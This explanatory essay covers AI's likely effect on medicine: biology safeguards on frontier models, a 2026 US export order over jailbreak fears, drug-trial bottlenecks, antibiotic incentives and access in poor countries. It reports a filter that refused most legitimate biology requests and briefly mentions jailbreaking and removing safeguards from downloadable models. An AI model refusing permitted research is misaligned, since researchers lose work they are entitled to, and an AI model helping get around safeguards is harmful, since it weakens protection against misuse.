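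Some developers let people download their models. A university can then run a model on its own computers, adapt it to a local language and keep patients' records private, though it still has to pay for the computing. The best downloadable models usually trail the best closed ones by some months. That delay matters little to a school, but it may matter more to a scientist whose problem only the newest models can solve. Releasing a model this way also creates a safety risk, because users can remove the safeguards and the developer can't take the model back.

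### Limits on biology

Developers have placed some of their strictest limits on biology, the field where Amodei expects the greatest benefits. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it blocked the model from answering almost all biology questions and sent them to a weaker one. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports a swift backlash from AI researchers.

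Anthropic filtered biology requests to Fable 5 because the model could give significant help to someone making a biological weapon, according to the company's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Dangerous and useful requests can look alike. For example, makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril by studying snake venom. The filter blocked too much at first because refining it before launch would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months.

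In August Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's filter, which cut the number of diverted biology requests by about 85% in its tests. Students and doctors gained most from the change. The model still refused virology, toxicology and molecular design requests, so drug developers couldn't use it for much of their work. Anthropic now offers Mythos 5.2, the same model as Fable 5.2 with fewer restrictions, to life scientists whose organisations pass its checks.

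OpenAI has similar rules. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* says that the company's standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work, and offers fewer restrictions to selected institutions with OpenAI service agreements. The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model* reports that the company also pays the access costs of vetted developers working on pandemic preparedness.

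Vetting keeps most of the benefit if the organisations that pass it do most of the useful research. It works less well for small laboratories, which may lack the staff or contracts that companies look for. *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a researcher's post on OpenAI's forum, argues that the rules shut out ordinary academics in Brazil and elsewhere. One complaint can't establish how common the problem is, but if it is common, the safeguards will hold back some of the people most likely to work on diseases that large drug companies neglect.

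### The June 2026 order

Governments can also decide who uses a model. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the step unprecedented. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, so the company cut off every user that day.

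The government feared that hostile actors could "jailbreak" the models, or get around their safeguards, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman (2026), in *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, mention concern about military intelligence services in China and Russia. Anthropic disputed the danger, arguing in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the jailbreak it had seen revealed only minor, known software flaws that other public models could also find. Outsiders couldn't easily judge who was right because the government had published neither the order nor its reasons, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* pointed out at the time.

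In late June the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. The interruption lasted less than three weeks, and Anthropic's other models kept working, so it probably didn't delay most benefits by much. The uncertainty it created may do more harm, because a hospital in Kenya or a laboratory in Germany now has to consider that it could suddenly lose access to an American model for reasons unrelated to its work.

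Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants the law to set out a transparent process for doing so. Bove reports that the company agreed to give federal authorities new models to test before release, and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Testing before release could delay a model, but that would disrupt users less than losing a model they had already built their work around.

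## From a discovered drug to an approved cure

Companies already use AI to develop drugs for patients who can pay. Venture capitalists have invested more than $40 billion in AI drug companies this decade, according to *AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026). It is harder to provide the other resources these drugs need. A promising molecule becomes a treatment only after years of tests, which need patients, clinics, money and time as well as intelligence.

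### The drug pipeline

Drug developers usually start with a target, typically a protein involved in a disease. They look for molecules that act on it, adjust the best ones to make them safer and easier to absorb, and test them in cells and animals. Then they ask a regulator for permission to test the drug in people. Phase I mainly checks safety and finds a tolerable dose. Phase II gives the first good evidence of whether the drug helps patients, and Phase III compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in a larger group. Finally, the regulator reviews the results.

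The durations and success rates below are rough industry averages, mostly from a blog post by the software vendor AI Magicx, *How AI Is Compressing 10-Year Drug Discovery Timelines to 18 Months*. The last column applies those rates to 1,000 drugs entering human trials.

| Stage | Usual length | People tested | Success rate | Drugs left from 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 1–2 years | 20–100 | 70% | 700 |
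| Phase II | 2–3 years | 100–300 | 33% | 231 |
| Phase III | 3–4 years | 1,000–5,000 | 50% | 116 |
| Regulatory review | 1–2 years | None | 85% | 98 |

About one drug in ten therefore reaches patients, and two-thirds of those that enter Phase II fail there.

*How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that developing a drug can cost $2.6 billion and take up to 15 years. The cost is so high partly because it includes failures: a company that wins one approval from ten candidates has to recover what it spent on all ten. Later trials cost the most per drug because they follow more people for longer. Bijan Salehizadeh, an investor at NaviMed Capital, told Primack and Rychlewski that Phase II and III costs are "massive", and blamed contractors, inefficiency and regulation for inflating them.

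### The bottleneck arithmetic

Suppose a drug takes T years from the first idea to approval, and discovery takes up a fraction f of that time. If AI makes discovery k times faster and nothing else changes, the new total is:

T(1 − f + f/k)

If a drug needs 12 years, 4 of them before human trials, then f is one third. Doubling the speed of discovery cuts the total to 10 years, and making discovery ten times faster cuts it to 8.4. Even instant discovery leaves 8 years. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the same argument in 1967 about the limits of adding processors to a computer.

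Raising the success rate can achieve more than saving time can. If twice as many drugs passed Phase II, 462 of the original 1,000 would enter Phase III instead of 231, and about 196 would be approved instead of 98, provided the extra drugs did as well as the others from then on. The trial cost per approved drug would not halve, because twice as many drugs would need the most expensive trial. If each drug costs $10 million in Phase I, $50 million in Phase II and $200 million in Phase III, the cost per approved drug would fall by about a quarter, from about $930 million to $700 million.

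Andreas Bender and colleagues made a fuller comparison in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery* in August 2026, modelling equal improvements in speed, cost and success at different points in the pipeline. David Shaywitz, a co-author, writes in Timmerman Report's *AI in Drug R&D* (2026) that raising clinical success rates had the greatest effect, especially around Phase II. At the rates in the table, preventing a fifth of the failures in Phase II would raise approvals by 41%, compared with 20% for the same improvement in Phase III, 9% in Phase I and less than 4% at regulatory review.

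Yet much of the AI work is on finding molecules, years before Phase II. Shaywitz says developers focus there because they have plenty of labelled data, and compares it to looking for lost keys under a streetlight. An employee of Noetik, which applies machine learning to clinical trials, argues in Asterisk's *AI After Drug Development* that developers rarely lack interesting ideas, but testing each one is enormously expensive and no one really knows how to make the tests much better.

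### Amodei's argument

Amodei accounts for slow trials in his forecast of 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. He argues that a few discoveries drive most progress in biology, that finding them depends on talent, that scientists can pursue many of them at once, and that drugs with large effects get through trials quickly. If he is right on all four points, the 8 years in the worked example are a poor guide to the future because they reflect the kind of drugs found so far.

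Amodei uses "discoveries" mostly to mean broad tools for measuring or changing living things, such as CRISPR gene editing. He estimates that biologists make about one a year, and that these arguably drive more than half of all progress in the field. Such tools have transformed biology, but their effect on the supply of medicines is harder to see. In 2012 Jack Scannell, who studies the drug industry, coined the term "Eroom's law" (Moore's law spelled backwards) for the industry's long decline in productivity. OpenAI estimates that the number of new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending has fallen roughly 80-fold since 1950, even though scientists gained recombinant proteins, genomics and automated screening over the same period. The tools may not be at fault, since Scannell also blamed more cautious regulators and the difficulty of improving on good drugs that are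 already cheap. Still, having ten times as many tools might increase the number of cures by much less than tenfold.

Amodei's case for talent is stronger. He notes that the same few people often make several major discoveries, and that successful projects are often small ones that seemed unpromising at first. Scientists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. An AI that had read the whole literature might have noticed sooner. However, scientists with one success also attract better students and more money, which makes a second success more likely. It is also easy in hindsight to overlook the other curious facts about bacteria that led nowhere. *Levers for Biological Progress*, an Asimov Press essay written partly in reply to Amodei, agrees that tools like CRISPR are important, but argues that slow experiments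 and the complexity of living things are the main obstacles to building AI that could help invent them.

Amodei expects AI systems to work on hundreds of discoveries at the same time, because many don't depend on one another. That would produce more drugs, but it wouldn't bring any one of them to patients sooner. Trials of drugs for the same disease also draw on the same patients. If 1,000 people with a rare disease are willing to join trials each year and each trial needs 500, only two trials can start that year, even if AI has designed 50 good candidates.

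The part about large effects matters most, and statistics support it, because a stronger drug can be tested on fewer patients. By the usual standards of a 5% risk of a false positive and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, a trial comparing the average result in two equal groups needs roughly 16/d² patients in each. Here d is the drug's effect divided by the standard deviation between patients. A weak drug with d = 0.2 needs 400 patients per group, while a strong one with d = 0.8 needs 25. Amodei says the average cancer drug extends life by only a few months, and he blames much of the slowness of trials on drugs like these.

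Imatinib, a leukaemia drug from the Swiss company Novartis, is a good example of the fast approval Amodei hopes for. It worked so well that US regulators approved it in May 2001, less than three years after the first patient took it. Amodei's example is the mRNA vaccines for Covid, which he thinks could have taken about two months instead of nine. But those vaccines had help from Operation Warp Speed, and their trials moved faster because volunteers caught the disease quickly during the pandemic. A trial of a drug to prevent Alzheimer's takes longer because it has to wait for healthy people to start losing their memory.

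Small trials also miss rare side effects, however well the drug works. If none of 300 patients has a particular reaction, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. That risk may be acceptable in a drug for a fatal leukaemia, but not in a pill that millions of healthy people would take for decades.

Amodei's timetable allows for a delay of around a year per drug, so researchers could learn from a failed drug and try again several times within a decade. If human trials and review still take 8 years, they would have time for only one attempt. The forecast therefore depends heavily on whether AI finds drugs more like imatinib than like the average cancer drug, or learns to predict what a drug will do in people before anyone takes it.

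Better prediction would help ordinary drugs too. Scannell stresses "predictive validity", or how well results in cells or animals match results in patients. In Decoding Bio's *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*, he argues that training AI on data from poor biological models only produces wrong answers faster. A slightly better model of a disease can help more than testing many times as many molecules on a bad one.

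### More ideas than scientists can test

In September 2026, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues published *AI in Science*, a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. They analysed 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models and surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. On average, the scientists said AI saved them nearly 7 hours a week, most of which they spent on more research. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. And 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research, such as experiments or data collection.

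Checking the output uses up some of the time saved. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Codreanu told Hall that 46% of those who saved time spent more than a quarter of it on checking, which is more than an hour and three-quarters for someone who saves 7 hours. How long checking takes depends on the field. A computer can check a mathematical proof, but a biologist has to make a protein and test it in a living system to check what it does. James Zou, a Stanford data scientist who builds virtual laboratories, told Hall that automated labs can so far do only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry.

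These are scientists' own estimates, and Hall notes that the online panels may have attracted frequent AI users. A growing backlog may also be a good sign, since a laboratory with more ideas can choose better ones to test. Codreanu hopes AI will help them choose, but acknowledged to Gamble (2026, *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*) that the study didn't measure how good the hypotheses were. About half of the scientists said AI encouraged safer projects in their own work. That is a difficulty for Amodei, because he says many of the great discoveries began as projects few people believed in.

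AI companies' own research also finds limits. Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) analyses 207,000 research sessions with Claude and sets out scenarios for faster science. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026), current technology gives an estimated gain of about two times in computational fields, and the most optimistic estimate is 16 times, but laboratory work holds back biology and chemistry. At OpenAI, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied 1,819 academic scientists and found that reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's scientific messages to ChatGPT. Even so, 98% of survey respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field.

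### How AI-discovered drugs are doing

Bender and colleagues call the evidence that AI has helped patients "disappointingly limited". Jayatunga and colleagues found in 2024 that 80% to 90% of AI-discovered drugs passed Phase I, well above the historical average. In Phase II, about 40% passed, which is similar to the rate for other drugs. This makes sense if AI has become good at designing safe molecules that the body absorbs well but not much better at choosing targets. Few of the drugs had finished Phase II, though, so the true Phase II rate could be quite different.

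Individual cases can make AI drug discovery look worse or better than it is. Verge Genomics used AI to identify a drug for ALS, a fatal nerve disease, but the drug failed to get past an early trial. *Computer-aided drug discovery*, a scientific review, warns that a long list of AI-assisted drugs in trials is not evidence of better odds of success. Many of them are cancer drugs, largely because researchers have unusually good data on the proteins involved.

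Better evidence is coming, because 2026 is the first year in which a meaningful group of AI-designed drugs has reached Phase III, according to Santoro (2026). The most closely watched is rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, uses generative AI to design drugs, and AI also helped choose rentosertib's target, a protein called TNIK.

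In the Phase IIa trial, 71 patients in China took either rentosertib or a placebo for 12 weeks. Researchers measured how much air patients could force out after a deep breath. Insilico Medicine (2026) reports an average gain of 98.4 millilitres at the highest dose. Particle.news' *AI-Designed Rentosertib Improves Lung Function in Phase IIa IPF Trial* reports a loss of 20.3 millilitres on placebo and liver injury in several patients. The result is encouraging, but each of the four groups had only about 18 people, and 12 weeks is short for a disease that progresses over years.

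In its Phase III trial, Insilico is giving 320 patients rentosertib or a placebo for 52 weeks. It treated the first patient in September 2026, and the lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if all goes well. Alex Zhavoronkov, who runs Insilico, says in Clinical Research News' *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (2026) that the company can go from nothing to a drug candidate in 9 to 18 months, but after that "you're moving with the speed of traffic". Insilico chose rentosertib as a candidate in early 2021, so approval in 2029 or 2030 would come eight or nine years later.

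Another drug is further ahead. IntuitionLabs reports that in December 2025 Generate:Biomedicines began a Phase III trial of GB-0895, an antibody for severe asthma that the company engineered with AI. Merck and Moderna have already announced a successful Phase III trial that combined Merck's cancer drug Keytruda with a treatment made separately for each patient. AI picks which features of the tumour that treatment should attack. Primack and Rychlewski see this more as AI making decisions for individual patients than as AI developing a drug, though the distinction probably matters little to patients whose cancer doesn't return.

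### The view from Novartis

Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of Novartis, joined Anthropic's board in 2026, but he rejects the prediction that AI will cure cancer in 5 to 10 years. According to *诺华CEO质疑AI业界的治癌预期* (Zhao, 2026), a Chinese report on his November comments, he thinks even shortening drug development from an average of 12 years to 8 will take ten years. He also hopes to raise the share of drugs entering human trials that win approval from 8% to 12%, which would yield 50% more approvals from the same number of candidates.

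Narasimhan says AI saves Novartis the most time before human trials, cutting up to 2 years from a stage that averages 4. By the formula above, that alone could bring 12 years down to 10. To get to 8, the industry would have to make discovery almost instant or shorten trials and review. Novartis also uses AI in trial design, patient recruitment and regulatory paperwork, according to the World Economic Forum's *Here's how AI is reshaping drug discovery*. Some of the remaining savings could come from these uses.

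Narasimhan's main reason for doubt is that people understand perhaps 5% of what happens in the human body, by Novartis's estimate. AI learns more easily from computer code and language, which people understand far better. The 5% can't be a precise measurement, because no one knows how much there is to understand. Narasimhan also benefits if people believe drug companies will stay essential. But he has seen many drugs fail, and his ties to Anthropic give him a reason to be more optimistic than he is.

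Narasimhan and Amodei disagree mainly about how long it will take to fill the gaps in knowledge. Narasimhan accepts that regulators might ask for less testing if researchers could show that they reliably predict a drug's effects in people. For the next decade, though, he expects companies to keep testing drugs in animals and then in people.

### Reforms that would speed up trials

For diseases whose patients can pay, companies have good reason to keep funding trials. Anthropic is buying small biotechnology companies and building its own laboratories, and Isomorphic Labs raised $5 billion in November 2026. So the better drugs AI helps find should arrive by default, though slowly. Coordination would mostly make them arrive sooner. In the 12-year example, cutting the 8 years of trials and review by a quarter would save as much time as doubling the speed of discovery.

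| Reform | How it saves time | Main risk | Who has to agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster recruitment | Software finds eligible patients in health records, and hospitals use standard contracts | Loss of privacy | Hospitals, ethics boards and patients |
| Shared trials | Several drugs use the same placebo group | One design flaw affects every drug | Rival companies and a funder |
| Early measures of success | A scan or blood test stands in for survival | Approval of drugs that don't help | Regulators and insurers |
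| Shared approvals | One regulator's review counts in several countries | One regulator's mistake spreads | Governments |
| Prediction instead of some tests | Proven computer or laboratory models replace some animal and human studies | Harm that the model misses | Regulators and companies that hold trial data |

Faster trial recruitment is probably the least controversial benefit. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) suggests that AI could match patients to trials by reading health records that staff now check by hand. A single company can buy such software, but it can't make hundreds of hospitals store records in the same format or accept the same contract. Salehizadeh fears that AI will mostly help with paperwork, leaving companies to negotiate with each site and enrol patients much as they do today.

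Shared trials need fewer patients. If four companies run separate placebo trials with 200 people per group, they need 1,600 people, but if they share one placebo group, they need only 1,000. Britain's RECOVERY trial tested several Covid treatments this way, comparing each with usual care, and showed within about 100 days that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, saved lives. Outside an emergency, companies have less reason to join because they give up control of the design and risk looking worse than a rival. All the companies would save money but none wants to go first, so this is a clear case for deliberate coordination by a public funder or a patients' charity.

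Judging drugs by early measures of success saves more time but carries more risk. In 2021 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved aducanumab for Alzheimer's because it removed a protein called amyloid from the brain, although trials had not clearly shown that it slowed memory loss. Medicare then refused to pay for it outside clinical studies, and the manufacturer abandoned it in 2024. The manufacturer had to convince the insurer as well as the regulator that the drug worked. Regulators can limit the damage by requiring a follow-up trial and withdrawing drugs that fail it, but patients may take a useless drug for years in the meantime.

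Replacing tests with predictions would save the most if it worked, and it depends on data that companies have little reason to share. Every other company can learn from a failed trial what to avoid, but the company that paid for it gains nothing by publishing the details. Pooling old results would not be enough because, as Shaywitz points out, two laboratories can run what looks like the same experiment on the same type of cell and get materially different answers. Researchers would need new data that many laboratories collect in the same way, and a funder willing to pay for it before anyone knows whether the predictions will be good enough for regulators to trust.

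## Diseases whose patients cannot pay

Companies pay for trials because they expect patients, insurers or health services to buy the drug afterwards, so they have little reason to run trials when expected sales would not cover the cost. Sales usually fall short because patients are poor, as with malaria, which kills about 600,000 people a year, most of them young children in Africa. New antibiotics also sell too little, but because hospitals that could easily afford them try not to use them.

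### How a company ranks two drugs

Suppose a company can develop either of two drugs, and each costs $1 billion to bring to market, including the cost of failed candidates. The first treats 100,000 people in rich countries and earns $30,000 from each after manufacturing costs, or $3 billion in total. The second treats 50 million people in poor countries and earns $8 from each, or $400 million. Now suppose AI makes both drugs cheaper to develop.

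| Development cost of each drug | Profit on the rich-country drug | Profit on the poor-country drug |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $2 billion | Loss of $600 million |
| $400 million | $2.6 billion | Nothing |
| $100 million | $2.9 billion | $300 million |

The poor-country drug breaks even once development costs fall by 60%, but an equal saving on both drugs still leaves the rich-country drug $2.6 billion more profitable. The rich-country drug also brings in 7.5 times as much revenue per dollar of development cost, as long as both cost the same to develop. To match that return, the poor-country drug would have to cost about $133 million, a cut of 87%, while the rich-country drug still cost $1 billion. Even if its development were free, the poor-country drug would earn only $400 million, compared with a $2 billion profit on the rich-country drug.

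The ranking matters less if investors will fund anything profitable. A smaller company could then develop the second drug once costs had fallen by 60%. But if trial sites and experienced staff are scarce, companies will keep using them for the first drug. A 60% reduction would also be hard to achieve with AI while trials remain the largest expense. In the earlier trial-cost example, doubling the Phase II success rate lowered the cost per approved drug by only about a quarter.

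Economists disagree widely about how strongly drug research responds to market size. Acemoglu and Linn found about 4% more new drugs for a 1% larger market. *Market size and pharmaceutical innovation* (Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues, 2015) found only 0.23% more with newer data.

The lower figure is probably closer to the truth. If 10% more revenue attracted over 40% more drugs, each drug would earn about a quarter less, and it is hard to see why companies would keep entering the market. The difference matters a great deal to anyone who wants to encourage drug research by enlarging a market. Dubois and colleagues calculate that each new drug requires $2.5 billion of extra revenue on average.

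### AI-designed antibiotics

In a footnote to his forecast about infections, Amodei says that drug-resistant bacteria, which keep evolving in hospitals, might prevent medicine from defeating every infectious disease. There is also an economic reason for doubt, because companies have little incentive to develop the promising antibiotics that AI is already producing.

In August 2025 a team led by James Collins at MIT used generative AI to design more than 36 million possible compounds and screened them by computer for drugs against gonorrhoea and MRSA, a form of *Staphylococcus aureus* that resists common antibiotics (MIT News, *Using generative AI, researchers design compounds that can kill drug-resistant bacteria*). The team made 22 of the compounds designed against *S. aureus*, and six strongly inhibited a resistant strain in the laboratory (AIhub's reprint of the announcement, 2025). The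 best of them, DN1, cleared an MRSA skin infection in mice. Another compound, NG1, killed drug-resistant gonorrhoea.

A second group searched a space of 46 billion molecules with a model that also accounts for how easily chemists can make each one, which earlier models often did not. *SyntheMol-RL* reports that the group made 79 compounds and found 13 that were potent against *S. aureus*. Seven of those differed substantially from known antibiotics. One, synthecin, worked on infected wounds in mice.

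These success rates are high for early drug discovery, but compounds that work in mice are still far from being treatments for patients. Fierce Biotech's *Generative AI models build new antibiotics starting from a single atom* reports that Collins is working to take the MIT compounds further with Phare Bio, a nonprofit antibiotic developer he co-founded in 2020. A cancer drug with similar early results would have a good chance of attracting a commercial buyer.

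### Why a reserve antibiotic earns little

Every use of an antibiotic gives bacteria another chance to evolve resistance to it. Doctors therefore keep the newest drugs for patients older drugs can't help. This protects future patients, but a company that earns money per dose loses most of its sales. If the company promotes the drug harder, it earns more, but the drug stops working sooner.

If 3,000 patients a year need a reserve antibiotic and hospitals pay $5,000 for each course, the drug brings in $15 million a year. At that rate, it would take 67 years to repay $1 billion of development costs, and resistance might make the drug useless before then. The American company Achaogen won approval for the antibiotic plazomicin in June 2018 and filed for bankruptcy in April 2019.

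Large companies also give up on antibiotics. According to CIDRAP's *Merck pulls antibiotic from US market*, Merck decided to stop US sales of Recarbrio, which treats several resistant infections. Henry Skinner, head of the AMR Action Fund, which invests in antibiotic companies, said that new antibiotics "sit on the shelf for long periods and generate little revenue". He worries particularly about children. Merck had done the studies needed for Recarbrio to be approved for them, whereas the smaller firms that now develop most antibiotics had completed only 10% of the studies in children that regulators required.

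Brad Spellberg, chief medical officer at Los Angeles General Medical Center, gave CIDRAP a less sympathetic explanation, saying that Recarbrio hardly differed from several rival drugs and "was never going to be used". Amesh Adalja of Johns Hopkins University mostly agreed that doctors have alternatives, but expected them to miss the drug for some difficult *Pseudomonas* infections. A drug may therefore sell poorly because doctors are holding it in reserve or because they don't need it. Anyone designing a scheme that pays companies regardless of sales has to distinguish between these two cases.

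The potential benefits are large enough to justify the attempt. The Committee of Public Accounts' *Antimicrobial resistance* (2025), a report by British members of parliament, says resistance contributes to an estimated 35,200 deaths a year in the UK. A summary from Senator Michael Bennet's office (2026) cites an estimate by the Center for Global Development, a think tank, that spending $63 billion a year on antibiotic research and access worldwide would produce $1.7 trillion a year in benefits, or about $27 for each dollar spent. That estimate covers access to existing drugs as well as new ones.

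### Paying for availability

Britain pays a fixed annual fee for some antibiotics, whether or not it needs them that year. NHS England's *Antimicrobial products subscription model* explains that experts score each drug on its value to the health service, and the score determines the fee. In England, the fee ranges from £5 million for an "important" new drug to £20 million for a breakthrough. A drug that scores less than half of the available points gets no subscription. In return for the fee, the company must guarantee supply and stop rewarding its sales staff for selling more.

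The contracts last three years at first, and the health service can extend them to 15. Over 15 years, a breakthrough drug could earn £300 million from England, or roughly $400 million. That is about a sixth of the $2.5 billion that Dubois and colleagues associate with one extra drug. But England accounts for only about 7% of the combined economy of the G7, a group of seven large rich democracies. If all seven paid in proportion, the top fee would be worth around £300 million a year, and ten years of it would exceed $2.5 billion. England's offer is therefore reasonable if other countries join in. Each of them has a reason not to, since a new antibiotic will exist for everyone once somebody has paid for it.

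The health service began with a pilot of two drugs, cefiderocol and ceftazidime-avibactam, described in National Health Executive's *NHS set to expand pioneering pharma agreement*. It then set aside £100 million a year for a larger programme, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Expanded ‘subscription model’ for new antibiotics to be funded with £100m* (2024). That is enough for five drugs in the top band. NHS England's notice inviting bids, *NHS Antimicrobial Resistance Subscription Model* (2024), gave a start date of 1 April 2026 for the expansion, but Marshall's *Antimicrobial subscription model to start in 2027* (2026) reports that contracts will now start in 2027.

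The United States has a larger proposal but has made less progress with it. Under the PASTEUR Act, the federal government would pay companies a subscription for access to critically needed antibiotics and antifungals. AMR.Solutions' *PASTEUR v2.0 reintroduced in the US Congress* (2026) describes this as pull funding in which payment doesn't depend on sales volume. Bennet's office says the bill would provide $6 billion. That is a little over twice the Dubois figure for one extra drug.

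Members of Congress first introduced the PASTEUR Act in 2020, and it had never received a floor vote when House sponsors reintroduced it in February 2026, according to CIDRAP's *Updated PASTEUR Act reintroduced in Congress to boost antibiotic development*. LegiScan's *PASTEUR Act of 2026* (2026) lists the House bill as referred to committees. *Young, Bennet Introduce PASTEUR Act to Fight Antimicrobial Resistance* (2026), from Senator Todd Young's office, announced that five senators from both parties had introduced a Senate version on 24 June. If the bill hasn't passed when this Congress ends in January 2027, it will have to be reintroduced.

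The European Union adopted two incentives on 25 November 2026, according to the German Center for Infection Research's *EU pharmaceutical reform adopted* (2026). Member states may join a voluntary subscription scheme, and a company that develops a priority antibiotic can receive a voucher that delays generic competition for a different medicine. The voucher doesn't require a new government budget, but health systems pay more for the other medicine during the delay. If that medicine sells for €1 billion a year and generics would have halved the bill, a one-year delay costs them €500 million.

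Pull funding also requires companies to find money for trials before they know whether they will earn the reward. Grants fill part of this gap by paying for the work itself. In November 2026 the Novo Nordisk Foundation promised $60 million over four years to CARB-X (2026), which funds early work on products against dangerous bacteria. But grant funders also pay for failures, and they may end up with an approved drug that no company can afford to keep selling. The AI-designed compounds will probably need both kinds of funding.

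### Advance market commitments

An advance market commitment is pull funding for products that poor countries need. Donors promise to add to the price of each dose until a fixed fund runs out. In return, manufacturers promise to supply further doses at a low price for years. The donors' promise must be legally binding, because they would be tempted to offer a company less once it had built a factory.

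In 2009 five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. Gavi, an international alliance that buys vaccines for poor countries, ran the purchasing. The scheme capped the long-term price at $3.50 a dose and aimed for 200 million doses a year. A company that promised to supply a given share of those doses for ten years could claim the same share of the $1.5 billion.

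GSK and Pfizer each promised 30 million doses a year at first, or 15% of the target, which entitled each to $225 million from the fund on top of the capped price of $3.50 a dose. Over ten years, each would receive $1.05 billion for 300 million doses at that price, and $1.275 billion with the subsidy, an average of $4.25 a dose. Pfizer was charging more than $100 a dose on the private market in the United States.

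Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder reviewed the results in *Advance Market Commitments* (2020). Companies had developed three pneumococcal vaccines, and more than 150 million children had received one, saving an estimated 700,000 lives. The economists compared this with the rotavirus vaccine, which reached poor countries at around the same time without such a commitment. In the countries that Gavi supports, pneumococcal coverage caught up with the world average about five years sooner than rotavirus coverage did. They estimate that 67 million fewer infants would have received the pneumococcal vaccine if its coverage had grown as slowly.

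Critics, including the sociologist Donald Light and the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, argue that donors overpaid. Pfizer and GSK had developed their vaccines for rich countries and would have finished them anyway, so in this view much of the $1.5 billion went to companies that had already covered their research costs. The critics gained some support when the Serum Institute of India began selling a third vaccine to Gavi at $2 a dose, well below the cap.

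Kremer and his co-authors reply that factories were the scarce resource. A company that already has a vaccine still needs a reason to build capacity for customers who pay $3.50. The Serum Institute's vaccine also arrived only around 2020, too late for a child born in 2011. The whole subsidy comes to about $2,100 for each of the 700,000 lives saved, which is cheap by the standards of rich countries' health services. But that figure leaves out the basic price of the vaccines and assumes that none of those lives would have been saved without the commitment. If Gavi could have bought half of those doses without it, the subsidy would come to about $4,300 for each extra life saved.

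The scheme may have been well worth the money and still more generous than necessary, so both sides could be right. Kremer helped develop the idea, so he isn't a neutral judge, and a single comparison with rotavirus can't rule out other explanations. The bigger limitation for AI-designed drugs is that the commitment supported vaccines near the end of development. Nobody has shown that companies would take a new molecule through ten years of trials in return for a similar promise.

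### How long poor countries have waited

When a disease affects both rich and poor countries, rich patients pay for the research, and poor patients mostly need a lower price and a way to get the product. The table compares when each product was first used in rich countries with when substantial supply to poor countries began or, for lenacapavir, when the first deliveries arrived.

| Product | Rich countries | Poor countries | Gap | What closed it |
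|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hepatitis B vaccine | Early 1980s | Early 2000s | About 20 years | Cheaper Asian vaccines, then Gavi |
| HIV combination therapy | 1996 | 2003–2004 | 7–8 years | Indian generics, the Global Fund and PEPFAR |
| Malaria vaccine | No substantial market | Pilots in 2019, wider use from 2024 | None to measure | Charities, public funders and Gavi |
| Lenacapavir for HIV prevention | June 2025 | November 2025 | 5 months | Early generic licences, the Global Fund and PEPFAR |

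The hepatitis B vaccine shows that a low price may not be enough to get a vaccine to poor countries. Asian manufacturers had brought the price below $1 a dose by the 1990s, and the World Health Organization (WHO) recommended the vaccine for all infants in 1992, but most of the poorest countries did not buy it until Gavi began paying in 2000. Rich countries were slow too. The United States did not recommend the vaccine for all infants until 1991, so most of the poorest countries were only about ten years behind it.

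Combination therapy for HIV cost over $10,000 a year until February 2001, when the Indian company Cipla offered it for $350. But that was still a large part of most African incomes, and at the end of 2003 only about 100,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa were receiving treatment, around 2% of those who needed it. The Global Fund, which pools money from many donors, and PEPFAR, the US programme against HIV, then paid for the drugs and the clinics. PEPFAR bought mainly branded drugs at first, but by 2008 nearly 90% of the drugs it bought were generic, so the same budget could treat many more people.

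Malaria vaccines had no large group of rich buyers. GSK had worked on its vaccine since the 1980s, with help from the US Army and later the Gates Foundation. Large trials ended in 2014, but WHO asked for pilots before it would recommend wider use. The pilots began in Ghana, Kenya and Malawi in 2019, and deaths among eligible children fell by 13%. Routine use outside the pilots began in 2024. Some of this delay came from real doubts about safety and about whether parents would bring children for four doses, but agreeing on who would fund the pilots also took years.

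Lenacapavir, an injection that protects against HIV for six months, is the most hopeful case. In a trial of young women in South Africa and Uganda, none of the 2,134 who received it became infected. In October 2024, eight months before US approval, its maker, Gilead, licensed six companies to sell generic versions in 120 countries. The first doses reached Eswatini and Zambia in November 2025. Gilead's US list price is about $28,000 a year, while two generic makers have agreed to charge about $40 a year from 2027. But the Global Fund and PEPFAR initially planned to supply only about 2 million people over three years, and the licences exclude several middle-income countries with many infections, including Brazil.

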